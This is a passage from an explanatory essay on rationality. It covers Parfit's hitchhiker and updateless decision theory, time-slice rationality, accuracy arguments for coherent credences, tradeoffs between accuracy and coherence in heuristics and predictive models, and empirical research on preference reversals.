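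*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows that the agent has to change the usual method in two ways. The agent has to evaluate policies, or rules for deciding, instead of single decisions, and it has to ignore its present observations when it does so. If the traveller compares policies but assumes that he is already in town, he still refuses to pay, because paying is worth $999,000 and refusing is worth $1,000,000.

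Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict with a related theory, functional decision theory. They compare the traveller and the driver's mental model of him to two working calculators doing the same sum. Neither affects the other, but if we imagine one giving a different answer, we must imagine the other giving it too. Similarly, when the traveller imagines refusing to pay, he should imagine that the driver foresaw it and left him behind. Yudkowsky and Soares add that everyone, including defenders of the rival theories, would be pleased to hear that a daughter they loved followed functional decision theory, since she would get more of what she wanted. They argue that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that people should hide from their children.

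Parfit could accept the point about the daughter and deny that it settles anything, because a parent might also hope that a daughter facing the robber had taken the drug. Yudkowsky and Soares do answer the related charge that the problem just rewards irrational people. The driver would rescue anyone she expected to pay, however he made his decisions. She differs from a predictor invented to reward agents for choosing whatever comes first in the alphabet. Nobody would adopt that rule because someone could invent such a predictor.

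Updateless agents keep to good plans for the sake of results, not to be consistent with their past choices. Suppose the traveller was unconscious throughout the drive and made no plan, and the driver took him because she already knew his character well. When he wakes up in town, an updateless traveller pays, even though he has no earlier choice to be consistent with. Now suppose he firmly planned to pay, but learns on the way that this driver rescues everyone she meets. If he has no moral objection to breaking his word, he keeps the money. In both cases he judges results as if he did not yet know he would be rescued.

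### The later self as a separate decision-maker

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, rejects that standpoint and defends time-slice rationality by asking what an agent's options are. A hiker who doubts that she can cross a raging creek isn't irrational if she looks for another way over, even if she could have crossed. Hedden concludes that what people ought to do can only concern decisions they can make now. No one can decide on a series of acts spread over many years and be sure of carrying it out, so the series itself can't be irrational.

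One of Hedden's examples uses Parfit's young Russian nobleman, who is a fervent leftist but knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now to give $50,000 of it to the left, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to the right. The two gifts would cancel out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both. If he believes a decision now would settle what he does at 60, he ought to decide to give to the left and never to the right. If he believes he can't control his older self, each gift is rational when he makes it, but together they cost him $100,000 and achieve nothing.

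Hedden says that a bad result of this kind is a symptom that can occur "even in the absence of any disease at all". This goes further than the symptom view, because Hedden thinks that people can predictably defeat their own purposes over time without making any mistake. The traveller in the desert should bind himself to pay if he can. If he can't, he need not have done anything irrational, either then or later. Hedden also mentions that rationality might require the ability to bind oneself. The fault would then be that the traveller's decisions in the desert failed to control what he did later, and he would still have nothing to gain by paying in town.

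Anthony DiGiovanni applies the idea to updateless decision theory. The traveller in the desert and the traveller in town share their values but know different things, so DiGiovanni treats them as separate decision-makers. Both want the rescue, but the one in town is certain that it happened, and nothing he decides can make it more likely. He therefore doesn't win by paying, even though the traveller in the desert wins if the driver predicts payment. If they fail to coordinate, the earlier traveller is at fault for not binding the later one to pay.

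In everyday life, intentions often work well enough because, DiGiovanni argues, they change what the later self wants. Someone who has dragged himself to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go home, and someone who has promised to keep a secret will usually feel bad about telling it. The selfish traveller's resolution doesn't change what he wants later, and it doesn't oblige him to pay, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige everyone else to follow it. DiGiovanni accepts, much as Parfit does, that it could be sensible to convince oneself in advance that paying is rational. But people may mistake an intention for a commitment, and give things up for a benefit that only a real commitment would have brought.

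Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, doubts that comparing one's later self to another person excuses inconsistency over time. If two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, at least one has made an undetected error, and Miller thinks the same is true of disagreements between earlier and later selves. This may be right about sums, but the traveller in town believes he is safe because he has learned it, not because he has made an error. Even an updateless agent would agree that he should believe it.

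### A device that forces payment

While he is still in the desert, the traveller would gladly buy something that forced him to pay. A device with a fixed fee, owed whether or not he got a lift, would raise his expected result from $10,000 to $989,010 before the fee if the driver took the device into account, so he should be willing to spend up to $979,010 on it. Joe Carlsmith, whom DiGiovanni quotes, imagines a bomb that will blow off the traveller's arm in town if he doesn't pay. If the traveller would use a bomb to make himself pay, Carlsmith asks, why not skip the bomb and just pay? Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that if it is rational to commit yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave as though you had made that commitment.

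DiGiovanni answers with another story, in which your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, finds you in town with the driver. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because you are already safe. The traveller in town is in the same position, so asking why he doesn't just pay is like asking why she doesn't just burn the money.

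A good reply to Carlsmith is that the bomb changes what is at stake in town. With the bomb attached, the traveller will lose an arm if he refuses to pay, so he will pay even if he thinks only of the future. Without it, he loses nothing by refusing, and his willingness to buy the incentive doesn't show that he should act as if he had it.

The comparison with the mother leaves out the prediction, though. Suppose the driver had rescued you only because she predicted that your mother would burn the $5. An updateless mother would then burn it, for the same reason that an updateless traveller pays. DiGiovanni would still say she gains nothing by doing so. So the two sides can disagree about the mother just as they disagree about the traveller. Their dispute is about whether an agent should judge its options by everything it now knows, not whether the traveller is the same person in town as in the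 desert.

### Visible boxes and a lost coin toss

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1 million in the second box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares say this has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem, with the full box in place of the rescue. Many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes, which suggests that their intuition about the driver comes partly from gratitude or from the thought of dying in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave the $1,000. They note that evidential decision theorists would take only the second box if they couldn't see inside it, and so would pay for a blindfold. They add that a rational agent shouldn't expect information to make it worse off.

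Counterfactual mugging is a more extreme case. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would hand over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and she asks for the $100. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. Unlike the traveller, who has already been rescued when he pays, an agent who pays after tails never gets anything in return.

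| View | Pays the driver? | Leaves the visible $1,000? | Hands over $100 after tails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slice rationality, with no means of binding oneself | No | No | No |
| Gauthier's "benefit overall" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Updateless decision theory | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the last column, Gauthier's view differs from updatelessness because the agent knows that a disposition to pay has brought her nothing and would now cost her $100. Time-slice rationality doesn't determine what to choose in the original Newcomb's problem, in which the second box is opaque. A reader suggested to DiGiovanni that someone who accepts time-slice rationality could still take only the opaque box, because she doesn't yet know what is inside and might treat the prediction as depending on her choice.

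Updateless agents also have to decide which earlier standpoint counts. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes someone who resolves that, if he is ever convinced of updatelessness, he will apply it using the beliefs he has today. Later he may reflect that he would have made the same resolution at 15 if he had known about the theory, and wonder why he shouldn't use his beliefs from then. The traveller has an obvious earlier standpoint, the desert, from which he would have wanted to commit himself, but an agent who meets the mugger without warning may never have had one. DiGiovanni objects that people still appeal to updatelessness in such cases, as though they had once existed in a void before learning anything about the world.

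### Whether "winning" can decide between them

Supporters of each view can claim that it wins. Updateless agents end up richer on average among everyone who meets the driver, while refusers do better among those who reach town. Carlsmith, who favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, concedes in *Can you control the past* that a two-boxer facing an empty box chooses between $1,000 and nothing, so taking the $1,000 wins. Defining winning as avoiding dominated strategies doesn't settle the dispute, because refusing dominates paying only if we hold the rescue fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that every theory has its own notion of dominance, and would compare theories by how much utility their followers get in practice.

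Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that this appeal to winning gives very little guidance. Their argument covers more than the hitchhiker case. They consider several meanings of "winning" and conclude that each either permits a huge range of beliefs and decisions or relies on assumptions that performance can't justify.

The requirement to avoid dominated strategies permits the widest range of choices. Suppose one traveller thinks p is 0.6. He expects $599,400 from being a payer and $400,000 from being a refuser, so he would choose to pay. Another thinks drivers tend to mistake honest people for liars, and puts p at 0.4. He expects $399,600 from being a payer and $600,000 from being a refuser, so he would choose to refuse. Both maximize expected utility, and neither accepts a certain loss. A third traveller might think only that p lies somewhere between 0.4 and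 0.6. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe a rule for such people that excludes some plans and lets them pick any of the rest. This rule also protects them from sure losses.

We might judge methods by how they do in the long run instead. Some methods provably approach the best possible results if an agent keeps trying strategies and repeats the ones that work. But this requires many attempts and results the agent can see, and a traveller who makes a fatal mistake in the desert can't try again. It also doesn't help someone who cares about the distant future and will never see how her choices turn out.

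A method's past success is useful evidence only if whatever made it work then still applies. Gut feeling may be good for judging people and bad for picking shares, and explaining why requires some view of how people and markets work. If we defend that view by its own past success, we need another reason to trust that success, and so on. Clifton and DiGiovanni also reject the suggestion that a method performs well if it recommends what already seems right, because that measures agreement with our intuitions rather than results.

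They conclude that we need principles we accept for reasons other than performance. Their examples include giving equal weight to symmetrical possibilities, preferring simpler hypotheses, giving more weight to hypotheses that make the evidence likely, and deferring to people who know more. When such principles don't settle a question, they favour suspending judgement. They admit that this may leave people who care about the distant future with no idea what to do.

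One commenter had never met anyone who thought avoiding dominated strategies was a complete guide to action, and Raemon, whose amended version of Yudkowsky's slogan appeared in the first section, couldn't tell whom the essay was arguing against. Clifton answered that arguments for norms of rationality often rest on avoiding sure losses, and DiGiovanni cited people who had rejected a decision rule because they disliked its conclusions. Another commenter thought "winning" was loose enough to include following the evidence and taking advice. The essay's defenders replied that this looseness was the problem. Someone who defers to experts because it usually works is still appealing to results, and has to say which results and why they will continue.

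A more interesting reply was that the word "winning" is a reminder that what an agent would do in a situation can affect whether the situation ever arises, as it does for the traveller. Lists of options and payoffs leave this out. The reminder is useful because it explains why comparing only the people who reached town is misleading about who gets there. But it doesn't settle which comparison a traveller who has already arrived should act on, and DiGiovanni could accept all this and still refuse to pay.

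The essay's argument is also weaker where there is plenty of evidence. If the driver has judged 500 earlier passengers and been right about 495 of them, almost anyone would put p near 0.99. That assumes the traveller resembles the others, but nobody in this dispute denies it. A traveller who can still choose what kind of person to be then has an excellent reason to become someone who pays. The argument is much stronger for the traveller in town, because more evidence about the driver's accuracy won't help him decide whether to set aside his knowledge that he is safe. Clifton and DiGiovanni's principles don't support consistency with past choices either. They concern how to form beliefs and what to do when the evidence runs out, and none of them implies that the traveller should pay because he planned to.

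## When the more accurate method is the less consistent one

Suppose a forecaster has credence 0.61 in some proposition p, say that it will rain tomorrow, and 0.4 in not-p, as in Julia Staffel's example in the second section. If she never bets, she may not care that a bookie could exploit her. But another argument for coherence still applies, because it concerns only how close her credences are to the truth.

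### Worse whether or not it rains

The Brier score measures inaccuracy, so lower is better. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and its ideal, which is 1 for a truth and 0 for a falsehood. If it rains, the forecaster scores 0.39² + 0.4² = 0.3121. If it stays dry, she scores 0.61² + 0.6² = 0.7321. Credences of 0.605 and 0.395, which add up to 1, would have scored slightly better either way.

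| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.4 | 0.3121 | 0.7321 |
| 0.605 | 0.395 | 0.31205 | 0.73205 |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.3042 | 0.7442 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The second pair dominates the first, which means it scores better whatever the truth turns out to be. In 1998 James Joyce based an argument for coherence on this kind of fact, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed it. If the forecaster wants accurate credences, she has a reason to give up the first pair, because she could improve on it without learning anything more about the weather.

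A graph shows why she can always do this. Her credence in p goes along one axis and her credence in not-p along the other. The coherent pairs lie on a straight line from (1, 0), the ideal credences if p is true, to (0, 1), the ideal credences if p is false. The Brier score is the squared distance from her pair to the ideal one. Her pair lies just off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends.

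The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the general theorem. It covers every continuous measure of accuracy by which someone with coherent credences always expects her own to score best. By any such measure, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible situation, while no coherent set has an alternative that is always more accurate. This defends coherence by its results, in this case accuracy, so someone who rejects the defect view can accept it.

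In the forecaster's case, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.00005, while the weather changes her score by 0.42. The only coherent pairs that score better than hers whatever the weather have a credence in p between about 0.60497 and 0.60502. If she keeps one of her numbers and changes the other to make the pair coherent, as in the third and fourth rows, she does better in one kind of weather and worse in the other.

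That matters when the evidence favours one of the numbers. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson discuss someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Her credence in heads is 0.7, but her credence in tails is 0.6. Every pair that dominates hers has a different credence in heads, so they suggest that she might rationally keep the credences she has. This is hard to accept, because a 0.7 chance of heads means a 0.3 chance of tails. But the example shows that dominance is a poor guide to repairs, because finding the better repair requires asking which credence was wrong. Given the known chance, her expected inaccuracy is 0.51. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, would lower it to 0.465, while keeping 0.7 and correcting tails to 0.3 would lower it to 0.42.

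### Avoiding inconsistency and being consistent

The last pair in the table is coherent, but if it rains, that pair scores 1.62, more than five times as bad as the forecaster's incoherent pair. The dominance argument shows only that at least one coherent pair is better than hers.

In *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*, Daoust (2020) therefore separates the claim that people ought not to be inconsistent from the claim that they ought to be consistent. A conclusive reason not to drink gin is not a reason to drink petrol instead. Similarly, the forecaster's reason to leave her present pair is not a reason to adopt 0.1 and 0.9. Daoust thinks this distinction reconciles Joyce with Niko Kolodny, who objects that a consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false.

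Daoust argues that a reason against being inconsistent need not be a reason for being consistent, even though those are the only two options, because there are many ways to be consistent and some have nothing in their favour. The forecaster should move to a pair that dominates hers, and any such pair she settles on will be coherent, but this supports only a few particular pairs, not coherence in general. The disagreement is partly about the word "reason". In practice, the argument doesn't support becoming consistent by whichever route is easiest.

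In some strange cases the argument doesn't count against inconsistency. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether p is true. If your credences in p and not-p are exactly 0.8 and 0.1, she makes p true. If they are anything else, she makes p false when your credence in p is above 0.5, and true when it isn't. With 0.8 and 0.1, your inaccuracy score is 0.05. The nearest coherent pair, 0.85 and 0.15, would score 0.045 if p stayed true, but the mind-reader would make p false and you would score 1.445. Every other pair scores at least 0.25.

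Joyce and Pettigrew accept that 0.8 and 0.1 are the only credences rationality allows here. This fits their view, since they value coherence for the sake of accuracy, and in this case coherence would make you less accurate. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein disagree. They think beliefs, unlike actions, are supposed to fit the world, not change it, so the dominance argument should still apply. The dispute resembles the one over Newcomb's problem, which also concerns whether to hold the world fixed when comparing options.

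Outright beliefs are a more ordinary case. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point, a false one loses 2 and having no opinion scores 0. Believing both p and not-p then always scores −1, so it would be better to believe neither. But in a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, someone who believes of each ticket that it will lose has 99 true beliefs and one false one, and scores 97 whichever ticket wins. Her beliefs can't all be true. If she gave up one of them, the rest would be consistent, but her expected score would fall to 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 96 = 96.03.

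Her credences can still be coherent, at 0.99 for each ticket. The inconsistency is only among her beliefs, as with the author who expects to find an error in her own book, and removing it would make her somewhat less accurate. Whether she should be consistent therefore depends on how bad it is to be wrong. If the penalty for a false belief were more than 99 points, she would do better to have no opinion about any ticket.

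### Getting closer to coherence

Nobody can make all their credences coherent, because there are too many of them and the logical connections are too complicated, so it is useful to know whether getting closer to coherence helps. Glauber De Bona and Staffel proved that, for a range of measures, moving in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences improves accuracy at every step, whatever the truth is. If the forecaster goes halfway, to 0.6075 and 0.3975, she already scores better in both kinds of weather. Konek notes in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that Staffel also found that such a step reduces how badly a bookie can exploit someone, though he thinks her argument needs a small amendment.

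The guarantee covers this route, but someone could become more coherent by another route and end up much less accurate. Credences of 0.1 and 0.895 add up to 0.995, which is closer to 1 than the forecaster's 1.01, but they score 1.611 if it rains.

*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) raises a further difficulty, which is that new evidence can make an incoherent person more or less coherent depending on what she happens to learn. For example, suppose someone gives these credences to tomorrow's weather:

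| | Wet | Dry | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Warm | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

Her mistake is in the second row, where 0.1 and 0.12 add up to 0.22 instead of 0.2. She updates by the standard Bayesian rule, dividing her credence in each combination by her credence in what she has learned. If the day is cold, she ends up with 0.5 for wet and 0.5 for dry, which is coherent. If it is warm, she ends up with 0.5 and 0.6, which is incoherent. If being closer to coherence makes people more rational, how rational she is tomorrow depends on the temperature.

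### A car buyer who ignores small differences

The comparisons so far have been between sets of credences someone might already have. People also have to choose methods for forming beliefs and making decisions, and David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that the better methods are often the less coherent ones. His main example is a choice between cars that all have the automatic transmission the buyer wants.

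| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

One buyer always takes the cheaper car and looks at safety only if the prices are equal. Her choices are consistent, because she ranks C first, B second and A last. Another buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and takes the safer car when prices are that close. She chooses A over B because B is only $400 cheaper, and B over C because C is only $800 cheaper. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she chooses C over A. Her preferences form a circle, like those of the academic with three contracts.

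Thorstad thinks the second buyer nevertheless decides better, because she won't accept a much more dangerous car to save a few hundred dollars. To check this, suppose each safety star is worth $1,000 to both buyers. Then A is the best car and C the worst. The consistent buyer picks the worse car in all three pairs and loses $1,200 on average. The inconsistent buyer does so only when she takes C over A, and loses $600 on average. She does better as long as a star is worth more than $400. If a star is worth less, always buying the cheaper car is the better rule as well as the more consistent one.

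A third buyer might count each star as worth $1,000 in every comparison. She would be consistent and would always choose correctly. This is easy with three cars and two features, so the example doesn't show that good decisions require inconsistency. Thorstad is concerned with people who have limited time and memory. A buyer comparing dozens of cars on dozens of features can't weigh everything every time, so she needs a rule for when to stop.

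Judgements of fact have the same structure. Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied a rule called "take the best", which someone might use to judge which of two cities is larger. She goes through a list of clues, such as whether each city has an airport, starting with the most reliable. As soon as a clue favours one city, she stops and picks that city. A city that does well on the top clue will therefore beat every city that doesn't, however badly it does on the others. One remedy is to keep going until one city is two clues ahead. Suppose the clues are as follows, with higher numbers suggesting a larger city:

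| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The take-the-best rule ranks C above B and B above A. The more cautious rule picks A over B after five clues, B over C after four, and C over A after two, so its choices form a circle. Counting all five clues every time would consistently rank A above B and B above C, so the circle results from stopping early.

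The evidence that the cautious rule is more accurate is indirect. Thorstad notes that if the rule demands a large enough lead, it becomes a simple count of all the clues, which often does about as well as a standard statistical regression. He also acknowledges that take the best is already quite accurate in many settings, and that extra effort sometimes makes judgements worse. He claims only that accuracy and coherence often conflict.

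### Complexity and variety

Thorstad identifies two sources of the conflict. The first is complexity. A simple method uses the same information every time, but a more complex one has to select what to consider, and may select differently when the same car or city comes up again. Nonhuman animals seem to make fewer incoherent choices than people, and nobody has credibly documented any in plants, though this comparison is only suggestive because plants have much less to decide. But Thorstad also points out in *Accuracy and Coherence* that people have explored outer space and cured a disease without being especially coherent.

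The other source is the use of several rules. No simple rule works well everywhere, so a sensible person learns several and switches between them, and two rules may give different answers to the same question. For example, a shopper compares two cereals carefully on her first trip and chooses muesli over granola. She then buys muesli out of habit and reviews the choice only occasionally. Over time, the muesli boxes shrink and the price rises. At her next review she switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since the week before.

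The switch looks like a reversal of preference. Thorstad adds that granola might have been ten cents cheaper the week before, which would mean the shopper turned down an even better offer of the cereal she now prefers. Her tastes haven't changed, and if she reviews on a fixed schedule, she may have learned nothing new. A shopper who looked only at quality every week would never reverse herself in this way, but she would keep buying a small, expensive box of muesli.

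Suppose muesli is better than granola by 2 points a week for the first 20 weeks of the year, and granola is better by 2 points a week for the other 32. A careful review takes 5 points' worth of time and effort, and checking quality alone takes none.

| Method | Lost by buying the worse cereal | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only quality, always buys muesli | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Reviews carefully every 13 weeks | 12 | 20 | 32 |
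| Reviews carefully every week | 0 | 260 | 260 |

The second shopper gets the best results, and she is the only one who chooses differently in two weeks when the cereals are the same. The third shopper switches as soon as granola becomes better, so she always picks the better cereal, but she spends far more on reviews than the right cereal is worth.

Defenders of time-slice rationality would deny that the second shopper is inconsistent, because she never has conflicting preferences at one time. They would say the cereal case shows only that consistency over time can lead to worse choices. The car buyer is harder for them to defend, since all three of her preferences follow from a rule she holds now. Thorstad also varies the cereal case by having the shopper buy for her Aunt Edna. She judges one week that Edna would prefer muesli and the next week that Edna would prefer granola, while believing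 that Edna's preference hasn't changed. If she remembers the earlier judgement and still accepts it, she has contradictory beliefs at one time. But she could instead conclude that the earlier judgement was wrong.

### What defenders of coherence can say

A more accurate method can be less coherent, even though a theorem shows that every incoherent set of credences has a more accurate coherent rival. Thorstad explains that the theorem compares finished credences and doesn't account for the work of producing them. Someone who already has credences of 0.61 and 0.4 can correct them in a moment. But a method that guaranteed coherence among thousands of beliefs might leave no time to look at the evidence, or might achieve coherence by ignoring most of it.

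A defender of coherence could say that it is a requirement of structural rationality and doesn't settle what people ought to do, all things considered. This position is consistent, and it is close to what Broome and Worsnip already say about the shopper and her bicycle. But its defender must admit that the car buyer may deserve praise for using a method that makes her structurally irrational. A bolder defender could claim that she ought to be as coherent as she can, no matter what. Kolodny's question of why anyone should be rational in this sense then becomes much harder to answer, because she would have truer beliefs and make better decisions by being less coherent.

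Defenders could also weigh coherence against accuracy, but they would then need to say how much coherence counts. In the car example, they would have to say how much money the buyer should give up for a consistent ranking, beyond what inconsistency costs her in bad purchases. It isn't clear how anyone would arrive at that figure. Philosophers who care only about accuracy would set it at zero, as would utilitarians when it comes to decisions.

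A more modest proposal, which Thorstad is willing to consider, is to choose a method for its results and then apply it as coherently as possible. This seems sensible when inconsistencies are easy to repair and the method makes clear what to repair. If the car buyer notices that her choices form a circle, she can ask what a star is worth to her. Reversing one of her three preferences at random would not help on average, for the same reason that it did not help the academic. In this proposal, accuracy comes first, and consistency is useful mainly for showing her what to reconsider.

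### When agreement is evidence

Another kind of coherence is agreement between several claims, which people often take as a sign that the claims are true. When two witnesses name the same burglar, each report supports the other, whereas two reports about unrelated matters can be consistent without supporting each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives two conditions that together make agreement among reports count as evidence. The reports must be independent, so that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one report doesn't help us predict the others. Each report must also have some credibility of its own. Suppose there is a 10% chance that John is the burglar before anyone speaks. A somewhat reliable witness would name him with probability 0.8 if he is guilty and 0.2 if he isn't. The odds of his guilt start at 1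 to 9, and each independent report naming him multiplies them by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

| Witnesses naming John | Independent and somewhat reliable | Later ones copy the first | Independent but worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% | 10% |

A worthless witness is as likely to name John if John is innocent as if he is guilty, so the report doesn't change the odds that he is guilty. Any number of such reports together doesn't change them either. On the usual definitions, this settles a dispute between the philosophers C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour in Lewis's favor. Lewis said that agreeing reports can establish a claim only if each has some initial credibility, and BonJour said that independence was enough. Michael Huemer gave an early proof that Lewis was right, but later decided that it relied on poor definitions of independence and of having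 no credibility. On his new definitions, agreement between independent witnesses with no credibility can raise the probability of what they say, though nobody has shown that it must.

Both conditions also matter for someone who checks her own judgements against each other. If they all depend on one mistaken assumption, they will agree for the same reason that copied reports do. Their consistency is better evidence if she reached them in different ways that are each somewhat reliable.

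Even then, more coherent claims are not always more likely to be true. Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring the coherence of two claims by how much the truth of one raises the probability of the other, C(A, B) = P(A | B)/P(A). In *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive*, Olsson (2001) applies this measure to two logical truths, which are certain and so have a coherence of only 1. Two equivalent claims with a probability of 1/10 have a coherence of 10, but they are much less likely to be true. Shogenji had compared the beliefs of someone who accepts only a few safe claims, such as that some rocks are heavier than others, with the whole of medical science. Medical science is far more coherent, but it almost certainly contains some errors.

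Shogenji replies that the comparison is unfair unless the individual claims are equally probable in both cases. Olsson objects that Shogenji's measure of coherence depends on those probabilities, so holding them fixed also fixes part of what is being tested. Keeping patients' diets the same makes sense in a test of a blood-pressure drug, but not in a test of a whole way of life that includes diet.

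The witness example shows the same thing with reliability held fixed. Two witnesses name John, who had a 10% chance of being guilty, and by Shogenji's measure their reports have a coherence of 10. If his initial chance had been 50%, the coherence would be only 2, but the probability of his guilt after both reports would be 94% instead of 64%. The less coherent reports are more likely to be true because John was more likely to be guilty before the witnesses named him.

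Olsson later extended the result to any measure of coherence that varies at all with the probability of what such witnesses agree on. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved a similar theorem using two sets of three claims. One set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are more reliable, so no ranking by coherence alone can be right in both cases. These theorems hold even when the reports are independent and individually credible.

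Critics question the definition of independence, or want to hold more things fixed in the comparison. The second approach may save the connection between coherence and truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough things fixed would make the connection true by definition. The theorems still allow a looser connection. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, more coherent sets of claims were also more probable in most cases, by almost every established measure. Olsson himself thinks that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs, as one would expect on the symptom view.

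### Models that disagree with their own future predictions

In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) tested how useful such a warning is. They studied statistical models that make predictions and then update them on new data. They call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after the next update. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance, but expects the next measurement to move this to either 80% or 30%, with equal probability. The average is 55%, so the model is incoherent. By their formula, a bookie could take up to 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, of the model's money with certainty.

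Exact Bayesian updating would prevent this, but it usually takes too much computation, so most models approximate it. The resulting inconsistency can affect which data a model collects next. Two standard formulas measure how much new data should reduce the model's uncertainty. One starts from the model's current prediction, and the other from the average of its expected future predictions. The formulas always agree for a coherent model. In 1,000 simulated settings, they disagreed on between 26% and 80% of decisions, depending on which of eight approximate models used them. The formula based on the current prediction led to worse results on average.

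Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict". The more incoherent a model was, the more the two formulas' ratings of the options tended to differ. But incoherence did not predict the loss from a disagreement, which depended on the model's accuracy. Two models were about equally incoherent, yet the formulas disagreed on 80% of decisions in one and 26% in the other, and the loss per disagreement was about nine times as large in the first.

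In some settings the warning is worth heeding. In a simpler test, an incoherent model using the first formula collected worse data than it would have by choosing at random. With the second formula, the same model did almost as well as one that updated exactly, even though its predictions were just as incoherent. Making its predictions more coherent also helped. But on real datasets, the most accurate model was often not the most coherent. One version or another of a model called TabPFN made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets. On every classification dataset, it was at least about ten times as incoherent as a rival that was generally less accurate. Reason and colleagues advise against using coherence to choose a model instead of testing it on data it has not seen. A model that updates exactly from false assumptions is perfectly coherent and can still be badly wrong.

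## People tested for both consistency and success

Psychologists can judge how well people think by checking whether the answers people give agree with each other or whether they are right. Kenneth Hammond called these standards coherence and correspondence. He argued that researchers often reach opposite conclusions about human judgement because they use different standards without noticing. Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, mostly agrees with him.

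*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) uses beliefs about HIV to show how much coherence and accuracy can differ. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is coherent. Someone who is 99.9% sure that it does, and 1% sure that it does not, is slightly incoherent, because the probabilities add up to more than 100%, but is far closer to the truth. South Africa's government once held a view like the first person's and delayed treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

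Research on base rates, or how common something is in general, illustrates Hammond's point. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. The answers hardly changed when the proportion of engineers in the group changed, which violates the rules of probability. Dunwoody and two colleagues later had people predict a long series of events, with a point for each correct prediction. When following the base rate earned 10% more than the alternative, people followed it 69% of the time. When it earned 10% less, they followed it 26% of the time. They seem quite sensible when judged by points earned, though similar practice didn't improve people's answers to word problems.

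Perfectly accurate beliefs have to be coherent, since the facts don't contradict each other. Whether more coherent people are also more accurate when they are partly wrong is an empirical question, and Dunwoody found little evidence on it. Doctors and other experts estimating the risks of sexually transmitted infections made some accurate judgements and some large errors of coherence. In a study of golf putting, steadiness and accuracy were strongly correlated (0.676), although a golfer who putts the same way every time is accurate only if she aims at the hole.

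Dunwoody adds a third standard, which is whether a judgement helps people reach their goals. This is close to what earlier sections called winning.

### Looking for the cost of inconsistency

Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for evidence that inconsistency makes people poorer, less healthy or less well informed. They found 107 articles on circular preferences and money pumps, none of which showed a real person being continually exploited.

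They found much more research on preference reversals, which are easy to produce with a pair of bets like this:

- a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1
- an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the first, but ask a higher price for the second when they imagine selling it. Suppose someone values the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the second for $5, let her swap it for the first, which she prefers, and then buy the first back for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

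Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four reported experiments that tested whether people lost anything because of them. In one, a third of choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds with a trader and was below 5% after nine. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. In a third, all but 2 of 54 participants stopped making reversals within three rounds. In the fourth, reversals were rare at first and stayed about as frequent, but the average loss from each fell by 39%.

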